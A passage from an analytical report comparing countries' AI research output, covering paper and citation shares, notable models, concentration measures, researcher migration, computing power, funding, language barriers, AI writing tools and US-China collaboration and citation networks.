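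Hung's data for 2025 support the claim about volume, with China at 35.9% and the other three together at 27.2%. In the AI Index's data for 2024, the two sides are about even, with China at 17.8% and the United States and Europe combined at 18.3%. The AI Index's figure for Europe includes Britain, but also Russia and other countries outside the EU.

#### The most-cited papers

American authors contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2021 and 46 of the 100 most-cited of 2024. China's count rose from 33 in 2021 to 34 in 2023 and 41 in 2024.

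These numbers are based on whole counting, and the ten places that the AI Index lists had a combined 155 credits in 2024, up from 119 in 2023. Part of the increase for countries such as Australia, which rose from 2 papers to 14, therefore probably comes from more papers with authors in several countries. The lists also change as citations accumulate. The United States had 59 papers for 2022 in the 2025 edition and 58 in the 2026 edition.

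The United States leads China by five papers out of a hundred, but Hong Kong counts separately from China here, with 15 papers in 2024. If at least six of those had no author in mainland China, adding Hong Kong to China would put China ahead.

#### Regions

The regional shares for 2024 show that some parts of the world produce little of the literature. The last column again excludes the 37.3% of credits with no known region.

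| Region | Share of papers | Share of those with a known region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 26.42% | 42.2% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 13.52% | 21.6% |
| South Asia | 8.25% | 13.2% |
| North America | 8.18% | 13.1% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.27% | 6.8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.21% | 1.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.83% | 1.3% |

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people. Even if a database were missing half of the region's papers and no one else's, its true share of papers would still be below 3%, so missing records can't explain the gap between its shares of people and papers. The region's output of peer-reviewed papers grew sevenfold between 2009 and 2019, from a very low base, according to the 2021 edition.

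#### Notable models

The counts of models come from Epoch AI, a research group that lists notable models. Its staff choose by hand models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it worked there.

The AI Index has published two sets of model counts by country for 2025. The original PDF of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) chapter lists 50 models for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, while the chapter's later web page lists 59 for the United States and 35 for China. The counts differ because the first set uses Epoch's list from 12 February 2026 and the second uses the list from 22 April, according to the revised version of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

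New models account for only part of the change. Epoch's total for 2025 rose by 7 between the two dates, from 95 to 102, while the credits to individual countries rose by 18, so Epoch evidently also filled in the countries of some models already on the list. The later figures are better, but they will probably change again.

### The figure of 23.2%

News reports about the 2026 edition often give a different number for China's share of papers. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China had 23.2% of the world's AI publications and 20.6% of citations. The citation figure is from the 2026 edition and refers to 2024, but the publication figure is from the 2025 edition and refers to 2023. The article's figure for China's share of AI patents, 69.7%, is also a year old. The 2026 edition gives 74.2%.

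China's share probably didn't change between 2023 and 2024, although the published figure fell from 23.2% to 17.8%. Almost all of that drop is due to missing data, because the share of credits with no known country rose from 20.65% to 39.25%. Among credits with a known country, China's share in 2023 was 23.20 ÷ 79.35 = 29.2%, the same as the corrected figure for 2024. This comparison is slightly rough because the AI Index must have revised its 2023 data between editions. The 2026 edition puts the American decline at 3 percentage points, but subtracting one edition's figure from the other's gives 1.9.

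Comparing model counts across editions causes the same problem, because Epoch keeps adding older models to its list. The 2026 edition uses a single version of the list and finds that the number of new models fell in every major area. The Next Web writes that China's notable models doubled, from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, but the 15 comes from Epoch's list as it stood when the 2025 edition went to press.

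### Why the rankings disagree

Most of these disagreements come from measuring different things. The number of papers reflects how many researchers a country has and how much they publish. Citations measure how much attention those papers get from other researchers, and a top 100 list covers only the most cited papers. Building a leading model takes a large company or a very well-funded laboratory, and a country can have many researchers without having either.

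Patents show the same split between volume and influence. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024, but American patents received 51.9% of citations from later patents between 2010 and 2024, while Chinese patents received 29.8%. Stanford HAI warns against treating these citations as a direct measure of technological impact, because inventors cite patents from their own country more often and patent rules differ between countries.

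The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China works with Peking University on a yearly index that combines 41 indicators into one score for each of 46 countries. Liu (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reported from the index's launch in July that the United States scored 78.4 and China 60.5. The gap narrowed from 22.0 points for 2023 to 18.0 for 2025. According to the institute, China still has fewer highly cited papers at the top AI conferences, which is where the United States had its largest lead in 2020. This is more credible coming from a Chinese state body, which has no obvious reason to flatter the United States. The overall score depends on how the institute weights 41 quite different indicators, so it can't settle which country leads.

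#### Research that companies don't publish

Counts of papers also miss work that nobody publishes. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, and universities on their own produced two. Yet companies on their own wrote only 6 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. The 2025 edition attributes the decline to many company laboratories publishing less often or disclosing less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size of their largest models or how much data they trained them on, and developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 notable models.

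The evidence is mixed on whether companies publish fewer papers overall. Their share of AI papers rose from 7.1% to 11.5% between the two latest editions. But the universities' share fell from 84.9% to 68.1% in the same year. That drop is far too large to be real, so the AI Index or OpenAlex has probably changed how it classifies institutions. Companies also still write influential papers with universities. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, more than the number companies wrote alone.

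Corporate secrecy probably lowers the American numbers most, since the United States has the most leading companies. Hung thinks this secrecy explains some of the American decline, as researchers move from universities to companies, but he doesn't measure how much.

Unpublished company research seems very unlikely to change China's lead in the number of papers. Companies account for about 24.5% of American AI papers in 2024, or 1.8% of the world total, and China leads the United States by 10.5 percentage points. To close that gap, American companies would have to publish almost seven times as much as they do, while Chinese companies published no more than they do now. A lead in influence is much less secure, because a handful of unpublished results could matter more than thousands of ordinary papers.

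### Whether concentration has risen

AI research is more concentrated than it was in 2000, measured by individual countries' shares of papers. Hung publishes shares for 11 countries, enough to calculate the combined share of the top two and closely estimate the Herfindahl index.

| | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two largest producers | US, Japan | US, China | China, US | China, US | China, US | China, US |
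| Top-two share | 36.4% | 41.2% | 43.6% | 32.6% | 39.1% | 47.9% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.157 |
| Effective number of countries | 9.8 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 14.5 | 11.1 | 6.4 |

The other countries account for between 25% and 34% of the papers. If none of them has more than 4%, they add less than 0.014 to the index in any year, so the effective number would be at least 8.8 for 2000 and at least 6.0 for 2025. The number for 2025 would still be lower than the number for 2000.

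Whether concentration rose between 2000 and 2005 depends on the measure. The top-two share rose by almost five percentage points, while the Herfindahl index barely changed. The American share fell as China replaced Japan in second place, so the top two countries held more of the total between them, but their shares were more equal.

The dip in 2015 is suspect because it coincides with the loss of the CNKI papers from OpenAlex. It may make the start of the series too low and so exaggerate Hung's main result on concentration, a statistically significant rise in the index from 2013 to 2025. Hung also computes his index over 12 units, the 11 countries plus the EU as a whole, so French, German and Spanish papers count twice. His estimated slope of 8.16 index units a year seems too small for his own country shares. On the usual scale, where a monopoly scores 10,000, that slope would raise the index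 by only about 100 points in 12 years, but the shares imply a rise of about 900 points between 2015 and 2025.

The result also depends on whether the EU counts as one producer or as 27. If it counts as one, the top-two share *fell* from 57.1% in 2000 (the EU and the United States) to 48.3% in 2025 (China and the EU), and the Herfindahl index went from about 0.18 to 0.17. Counting countries separately makes sense when the question is who takes part in research. But treating the EU as one might be reasonable when the concern is that a few centres of power set the direction of the field, and by that count concentration has changed very little.

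China accounts for all of the rise in concentration between countries. If we leave it out and recalculate the other countries' shares, the index falls from 0.110 in 2000 to 0.069 in 2025, and the effective number of countries rises from about 9 to more than 14. (If we again allow for unlisted countries with up to 4% of the papers each, the 2025 index could be as high as 0.094, which is still lower than in 2000.) AI research outside China has spread more evenly, mainly because the American share shrank and India's grew.

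The latest movement can be checked against the AI Index, where the top two countries, now China and India, had 40.9% of credits with a known country in 2023 and 41.7% in 2024. With so much data missing, this difference is negligible.

Among other kinds of output, patents have become more concentrated and open-source software less so. In 2015 the United States had the largest share of newly granted AI patents, 42.8%, so the Herfindahl index for patents can't have been above 0.43. By 2024 China had 74.2%, which alone put the index above 0.55. Among AI projects with at least ten "stars" (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, the American share fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 31.7% in 2025, so the index must have fallen from at least about 0.6 to at most 0.32. Many Chinese developers use domestic sites instead, so the true American share today is probably even lower.

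Notable models are much more concentrated than papers. The effective number of countries for 2025 is 2.4 on the April list and 2.3 on the February list, so the revision that raised the American total from 50 to 59 barely changed it. The United States and China together have 88% of the country credits on the April list.

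## Why a few countries stay ahead

An early lead in both papers and large models can help a country stay ahead. Students go to the best laboratories, and some stay and train students of their own. Companies that sell AI services can spend the income on more chips. The evidence for this effect is fairly good for people and chips, but much weaker for public funding and barriers to publishing.

### People

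NeurIPS, one of the largest and most selective machine-learning conferences, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of these authors in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). They recorded where each author works and treated the country of their first degree as their country of origin.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
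| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-trained authors in the US for each US-trained author in China | 46 | 30 |

China gained both because it trained more of the authors and because a larger share of them stayed. Chinese-trained authors working in China made up about 26% of the 2022 sample (57% of 46%) and 39% of the 2025 sample (69% of 57%). If the share who stayed had not changed, the 2025 figure would have been about 32%, so each cause explains roughly half of the rise. Ma and Yang think more graduates stay because China's AI industry offers more jobs and because American visa rules have tightened, but they don't separate the two effects.

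The United States keeps 89% of its graduates, more than South Korea (77%), China (69%) or Europe (60%). But only 13% of the authors took their first degree there, so graduates of American universities who stayed make up about 12% of the sample. Roughly two-thirds of the authors working in the United States took their first degree elsewhere, compared with around 5% of those working in China.

The study also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the difference between the number of sampled authors who work in a country and the number who took their first degree there. Of a little over 10,000 sampled authors, 34% work in the United States and 13% took their first degree there, a difference of about 2,100 people. The figures therefore count moves over whole careers, not just those made in 2025, and a country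 can keep a large net gain for years after people stop arriving.

Researchers who have moved abroad tend to stay. Carnegie Endowment (2025) returned to an earlier sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 to see whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States in large numbers. Of 100 who worked at American organisations in 2019, 87 were still in the country in 2025 and ten had gone back to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

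Fewer new people seem to be coming to the United States, though. According to Stanford HAI, the country's net inflow of AI authors and inventors, as a 12-month average, fell from 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These data leave out talent in China, the largest source of NeurIPS authors, and recent moves may take time to show up. If the fall is real, past arrivals could sustain the American lead in people for years, after which it could weaken.

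The NeurIPS figures have some limits of their own:

- NeurIPS is one conference, and it misses medical AI research that appears in medical journals as well as work that companies don't publish. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, which may partly reflect how much less American companies now disclose.
- The study counts authors. If Chinese teams put more names on each paper, China's share of authors will be higher than its share of papers.
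- A first degree is a rough guide to origin. Someone who grew up in India and took a first degree in Boston counts as American, so the figures probably understate how much the United States relies on people from abroad.
- The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample. If it was about the size of the 2019 one, its margin of error was around four percentage points. The changes for China and the United States are too large to be chance, but smaller ones may not be.

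### Computing power

Training and running large AI models takes specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026).

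Ownership of AI computing power is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's total. Google alone has about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Chinese companies together own just over 5%.

That last figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Adding these chips would raise the Chinese share to roughly 9%, and using the highest estimate, 1.6 million, would raise it to roughly 13%.

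The trend is less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the American share of AI supercomputer performance at about 70% in 2019 and 75% in March 2025. China's share rose from about 20% to 40% in 2022, then fell to 15%, but the peak may come from patchy data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds, because outsiders can verify only some of the country's systems. Older leaders in scientific computing, including Germany, Japan and France, now have what Epoch AI calls marginal roles in AI computing.

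Supercomputers in general, like papers, have spread to more countries but are still concentrated in a few. The number of countries with machines on the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, rose sharply until the mid-2010s and then settled at 56. Yet four countries held 74% of the listed capacity in 2023, according to *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025).

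Counts of data centres are a poor substitute for these measures. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, but a small server hall counts the same as a huge AI facility. Location also doesn't determine who can use a machine, since researchers anywhere can rent one through a cloud service if they can pay and export rules allow it.

Whether this hardware helps a country publish more is a separate question. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 6,517 papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The papers were submitted to eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Most were accepted, but about 600 were rejected by or withdrawn from one of the conferences. A language model extracted the GPU details from each paper, and 229 first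 authors answered a survey about 312 papers.

The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Only the 13% of papers that trained a model from scratch used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Citations correlated modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing speed. Accepted papers used somewhat more computing power on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

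The data behind these results are incomplete, because only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. Among the 140 papers whose published number could be compared with the author's own answer, 46% had used more GPUs than stated and 15% had used fewer. Some of the extra GPUs probably went on experiments that were left out of the paper, so the true median may be higher than four. The correlations also can't show whether GPUs lead to better papers or whether famous laboratories attract both GPUs and citations.

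China leads in papers, and now in NeurIPS authors, although it has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. A group with no GPUs may be unable to take part in AI research, but beyond a fairly low threshold, extra chips seem to matter mainly for building large models, where the United States is still ahead.

### Money

Companies have largely replaced governments as the owners of large AI machines. The private share of AI computing capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, and private ones by 2.7. Companies fund this growth with capital spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes. A public programme of a given size therefore buys a smaller share of the world's capacity than it did a few years ago.

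Income from earlier models helps pay for later ones, which favours companies already in the lead. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn between them. Investors widen the gap. *US vs China*, an anonymous online dashboard, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The source is weak, and because its figures leave out state funding, the ratio of 23 to 1 probably overstates the difference in resources.

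Funding clearly comes first for large models, because nobody can train one without paying for chips. It is much less clear whether funding comes before a country's output of papers. In Hao and colleagues' study, 85.5% of the papers that named a type of funder had government money, 29.3% had company money and 10.3% had foundation money. But only about 15% of all the papers gave such details, and the study did not examine whether national output rose after funding did. It found no consistent relation between a country's income per person and its number of funded papers.

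The Chinese government published its national AI plan in 2017, six years after China had passed the United States in AI journal articles in Web of Science, so the plan can't have caused that lead. Earlier spending on universities may well have helped. But governments also like to fund fields in which their researchers already do well, so high output can attract funding as well as result from it. A convincing test of whether funding raises output would need a change in funding unrelated to a country's existing strength in AI.

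### Conferences, visas and English

Leading conferences mostly meet in rich countries, so many researchers from poorer ones need a visa and an expensive flight. The 2026 NeurIPS workshops, for example, are in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers accepted 48 workshops for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta. Judging by the acceptance rates, they received about 220 proposals for Sydney and 110 for each of the other cities, and nearly all the successful teams got their first choice. American visa rules and the cities' distances from East Asia might both explain Sydney's popularity, but that is a guess.

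Missing a conference probably affects careers more than paper counts. An author who can't travel may still publish the paper but loses a chance to meet future employers and co-authors. Registration fees add to the cost of attending. Estimating how much these barriers change national shares would require knowing how many authors applied for a visa or fee waiver and didn't get one.

Visa rules can also work against the leading country. If tighter American rules keep some Chinese graduates at home, as Ma and Yang think, they reduce the migration that had helped keep the United States ahead.

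English is a more widespread barrier, because most influential journals and conferences use it. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) mentions two of the burdens that native speakers don't face: spending time working in English-speaking countries and paying professional editors. A country with an advantage in English keeps it without further effort, at least until software can do the editing.

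### AI writing tools

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how scientists' output changes when they start using large language models. The study collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 from the repositories arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science).

To detect AI-assisted writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites. They counted an author as a user from the date of the author's first abstract that looked machine-assisted. They then compared each user's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using the tools.

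Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. Names are a rough proxy for native language, but the pattern is consistent with the tools saving the most time for people who find writing in English hardest. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* also fits this explanation, since those scientists probably have the most to gain.

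These differences are large enough to affect national shares. On arXiv, if everyone in both groups used the tools and the gains were real, the first group's output would rise by about 16% relative to the second's:

1.430 ÷ 1.237 ≈ 1.16

No one in the first group would have needed to hire or train any new researchers. However, Kusumegi and colleagues left out papers in core AI fields to avoid confusing the effect with the general boom in AI research, so the effect on AI papers could be larger or smaller.

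The tools may also not have caused all of the increase. Someone who writes many papers has more chances to produce one that the detector flags, so adoption would coincide with a productive spell even if the tools had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and that their detector misses authors who heavily edit the machine's text.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that the quality of a paper's writing has become a less reliable sign of the quality of its research. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they did. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, another leading machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern. If editors can no longer judge by the writing, they may rely more on the reputation of authors and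 institutions, which would again favour the established countries.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles in health informatics and concluded that AI assistance with writing is not simply a sign of lower quality.

Still, more papers don't necessarily mean more research capacity, which depends on how many people can do research and what equipment and data they have. Faster writing leaves more time for research and removes an obstacle unrelated to scientific ability, but a country whose output grows by 40% this way may have no more researchers or chips than before. Some of the growth in non-English-speaking countries since 2022 may have come about this way, and counting active authors as well as papers would help to check. Faster writing can't explain how China took the lead, which happened long before these writing tools existed.

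### How other countries have caught up

China's rise shows that a lead can be overturned, and much of its talent now develops at home. The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers behind seven main papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, published up to April 2026. More than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned home, but this is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because those who stayed in the United States would seldom appear on a Chinese company's papers. The pattern is therefore compatible with the finding that 87 of 100 stayed in the United States.

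Catching up has taken China a lot of resources. About 31% of the Chinese-trained authors at NeurIPS 2025 work in other countries, which get part of the benefit of their education. China's chips are also less powerful on average. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips, as 何 reports, but only about 10% of the computing power, so it needs about twice as many chips as other countries do for the same work.

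American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, are an important reason the United States stays ahead in large models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI also calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. China has overtaken the United States in papers, but its lack of advanced chips makes it much harder to do the same in large models.

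South Korea and Singapore have made gains on a smaller scale. In Ma and Yang's ranking of institutions, South Korea's KAIST rose twelve places between 2022 and 2025 to reach third. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th, and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Stanford HAI finds that Singapore has about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, almost as many as Switzerland, which has the most. In 2025, slightly more of these people left South Korea and Singapore than moved there, so recent recruitment from abroad doesn't seem to explain either country's rise. However, the data exclude China, so recruitment from there could still have contributed.

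These are wealthy countries with strong universities, but those advantages don't guarantee that a country stays ahead. ETH Zurich and Oxford both dropped out of the same ranking. India, which now publishes roughly as many AI papers as the United States, had no institution in the ranking in either year. India's share of NeurIPS authors fell by two percentage points, and it had the largest net outflow of any country in Stanford HAI's data for 2025.

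## How countries collaborate on and cite AI research

China and the United States write more AI papers together than any other two countries. They published 9,660 joint papers in 2021, according to Stanford HAI, compared with 3,560 for the United States and Britain. But the count alone doesn't show that China and the United States work together closely. They are the two largest producers of AI papers, so they would have many joint papers even if their researchers chose foreign partners at random.

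Raw counts also hide ties that matter a lot to small countries. Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France in 2021 and Tunisia wrote only 52, but those 52 were a much larger share of Tunisia's international work. The map in NCSES's *AI collaboration network, by country* (2024) links two countries only if they wrote at least 400 articles together between 2003 and 2022. ETO leaves out any year in which a pair wrote fewer than 25. Such thresholds can exclude a small country's main partner.

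Percentages can overstate how closely a country works with a large partner. The United States makes up a large share of almost every country's collaborations simply because it is large. A fair measure has to account for the size of both partners.

### Comparing the real network with random ones

Gallo and colleagues did this with 1,992,760 papers from 1990 to 2021 that OpenAlex classifies as AI, leaving out those with no recorded location. They also collected 1,239,696 papers on other subjects, published up to 2023, that cite the AI papers.

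For each year they built two networks of countries, in which every link has a number called its weight. In the collaboration network, the weight is the number of papers that researchers in the two countries wrote together. In the citation network, it is the number of times papers from one country cite papers from the other.

Each country then has two totals. Its degree is the number of countries it is linked to, and its strength is the sum of the weights of its links, which for Tunisia in 2021 was 352. The question is how the network would look if countries kept these totals but otherwise had random partners. To answer it, the researchers looked for the probabilities P(W) of all possible networks W that give the highest entropy, a standard measure of randomness:

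S = −Σ P(W) ln P(W)

The only condition is that every country keeps its real degree and strength on average. They drew 500 random networks for each year from the result. A link's average weight across the 500 is its expected weight, and the standard deviation measures how much the weight varies among them. The score for each link is

z = (observed weight − expected weight) ÷ standard deviation

Gallo and colleagues call a collaboration significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

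This threshold is stricter than it sounds. In the researchers' formula, the probability of a link's weight falls by a constant factor with each extra paper, so the standard deviation is about as large as the average unless the average is very small. Two countries with an expected weight of 100 papers therefore need roughly 300 to reach a score of 2. If they wrote none together, their score would be about −1.

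By this measure the United States has significant ties with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China has such ties with 17, mostly neighbours or old allies such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two countries have similar numbers of international collaborations, but the United States spreads its own across more countries.

The largest European producers have significant ties with smaller neighbours but not with one another, and Gallo and colleagues conclude that European AI research lacks internal integration. But the threshold for a significant tie, three times as many joint papers as expected, may just be hard for two large countries to reach. Britain and Germany could work together more than average and still miss it.

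### Whether the United States and China are drifting apart

The tie between the United States and China isn't significant either. The two countries write fewer joint papers than expected, and the shortfall has grown since 2000. Their joint papers increased throughout, and they have been each other's largest partner since 2008, but the expected number rose faster. The same is true of citations between them.

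A weaker link than expected is not a broken one, and how weak it looks depends on what the researcher expects. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and its figures for 2020 to 2024 allow a simpler check. Of every 100 collaborations between two countries, about 34.6 involved the United States, 29.8 involved China and 12.4 involved both. The American share of each side's collaborations was therefore

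China: 12.4 ÷ 29.8 ≈ 42%

all other countries: (34.6 − 12.4) ÷ (200 − 34.6 − 29.8) ≈ 16%

The 200 appears because each collaboration counts once for each of its two countries. At these conferences, China worked with the United States far more than other countries did.

Part of the contradiction may come from the choice of conferences, since joint US-Chinese papers are unusually common at the top ones. More of it probably comes from the random networks, in which small countries spread their few papers over many partners. The largest countries can then reach their totals only through papers with each other, which makes the expected number of joint US-Chinese papers very high.

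The downward trend is more convincing than the level, because it appears in all three versions of the random network that Gallo and colleagues tried, and a different method gives a similar result for recent years. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39.35 million papers in all sciences from 2000 to 2022 and estimated how much countries favour each other after allowing for the distance between cities and how much each city publishes. The United States and China showed almost no preference for working together, and this preference has weakened further since 2015.

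The shortfall in AI papers had been growing for well over a decade when, in 2018, the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative, which investigated many academics with Chinese ties. Politics therefore can't explain how the trend began, though recent restrictions may have added to it. One possible cause is distance, which Wu and colleagues found to be a growing obstacle to international collaboration.

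### Countries between the two

To see how other countries' ties were changing, Gallo and colleagues tracked two z-scores for each pair of countries from 2000 to 2021, one for joint papers and one for citations in both directions. They smoothed both series and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, then used an algorithm to sort the paths into four groups by shape. Both scores rise in one group, which the researchers call convergence, and fall in another, which they call divergence. The other two groups are mixed.

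Among the 30 most productive countries, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. Brazil and Russia were among those that moved towards China but showed no clear trend towards or away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved towards both.

The researchers repeated the analysis with two other kinds of random network. The first corrects for variation in countries' totals between random networks. The second starts from the real network and repeatedly swaps partners between pairs of links, keeping every country's strength exactly the same.

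| Country | Main method | Corrected method | Partner swapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, Germany | Towards US, away from China | Same | Same |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Towards China, away from US | Same | Same |
| France, Netherlands, Israel | Towards both | Towards both | Towards only one |
| Canada, Italy, Japan | Towards both | Towards both | Towards neither |
| Australia | Towards China | Towards both | Towards neither |
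| Spain | Towards China | Towards China | Towards neither |

The first two rows hold up well, but the group of countries moving towards both powers is empty when partner swapping is used. Gallo and colleagues trust their main method more because swapping may need an impractical number of steps to randomise the heaviest links. That objection is fair, but they also present these countries as bridges that could hold global AI research together, which is a strong claim about a group whose existence depends on the method.

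They claim more broadly that AI research is polarising into two spheres of influence. However, the paths show direction, and a sphere of influence also depends on how close countries are to each side. India's tie with the United States weakened sharply but is still significant. Britain moved away from China, yet British researchers co-write more AI papers with researchers in China than with those in any other country, according to Digital Science. Rescaling also removes the size of each change before the sorting, so a slight drift and a large one can end up in the same group.

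OpenAlex uses software to identify AI papers and files computer vision under a separate subfield, so the data probably omit much computer vision research. Most OpenAlex works from the early 2000s also have no country recorded, which makes the starting point of every path uncertain. The loss of Chinese-language papers from the database after 2011 is less of a problem for the collaboration network, because few of them probably have foreign co-authors.

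Other evidence does support a general shift towards China. Wu and colleagues found that before 2010 other countries tended to favour the United States as a partner, and that the preference then gradually reversed. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and covers more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, including AI. It divides the joint papers of two countries, weighted by their shares of the authors, by the geometric mean of the two countries' total output:

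intensity = joint papers ÷ √(output of A × output of B)

On this measure, Saudi Arabia rose from China's 46th closest partner in 2005 to its eighth in 2024. Italy's ties with China have deepened since the early 2010s, which ASPI links to tight Italian research budgets after the European debt crisis. Britain's ties with China levelled off from 2021. Its national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022.

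### Who cites whom

Wu and colleagues found that distance has a strong and growing effect on who writes papers together but almost none on which foreign papers researchers cite.

When citing papers, most countries favour their own research, then American research. Other countries still cite Chinese papers less than expected, even as they increasingly choose Chinese partners. American researchers show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, while Chinese researchers cite American work far more readily.

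Gallo and colleagues find that the United States and China exchange less knowledge than expected, but they add citations in both directions together, which hides this imbalance. Their result therefore can't show whether both countries ignore each other or only one does. Wu and colleagues' evidence suggests that the shortfall comes mainly from American researchers citing too little Chinese work, at least across the sciences as a whole. Language and the quality of the papers may be among the reasons.

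Researchers also use tools from other countries. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* (Knight) found that Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, featured in 106 Chinese papers in 2025. Many of those papers presumably had no American co-author.

### What joint papers gain

In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues studied about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last-named author. A paper counted as a US-Chinese collaboration if its last author worked in one country and at least one co-author worked in the other.

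They then compared joint papers with papers that had no author from the other country but matched them in year, team size and the last author's institution. Chinese-led papers with an American co-author received more citations within two years of publication throughout the period. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade but brought a clear gain in the last five years. The gain was larger in AI than in the seven other areas of computer science they examined. (International teams in medical AI have a citation advantage too.)

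The result held among papers with the same last author, so stronger laboratories are unlikely to explain all of it. But researchers may reserve collaborations across the Pacific for their most promising ideas, and matching papers by author can't correct for that.

A joint US-Chinese paper may also gain citations because it has a home audience in both countries. AlShebli and colleagues checked for this by counting only foreign citations, but for an American-led paper those still include citations from China. If Chinese researchers favour papers with Chinese co-authors, as their strong preference for domestic work suggests, some of the gain is extra attention in China. A better check would exclude citations from both countries. The joint papers were also more likely to appear at five top AI conferences whose reviewers don't see authors' names, which is harder to explain by a home audience.

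The United States' most-cited collaborations were with China, but China's collaborations with India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada were cited more than those with the United States. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States might therefore lose more from a split between the two countries, though they call this exploratory.

Much of the joint AI research between the United States and China depends on scientists who have moved from one country to the other. AI scientists in China who had come from the United States had an American co-author on 54% of their papers, compared with 3% for similar colleagues who had not moved. AI scientists in the United States who had come from China had a Chinese co-author on 42% of their papers, compared with 1.5% for similar colleagues. If fewer researchers move between the two countries, the number of joint papers may keep falling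 for years.

### Since 2021

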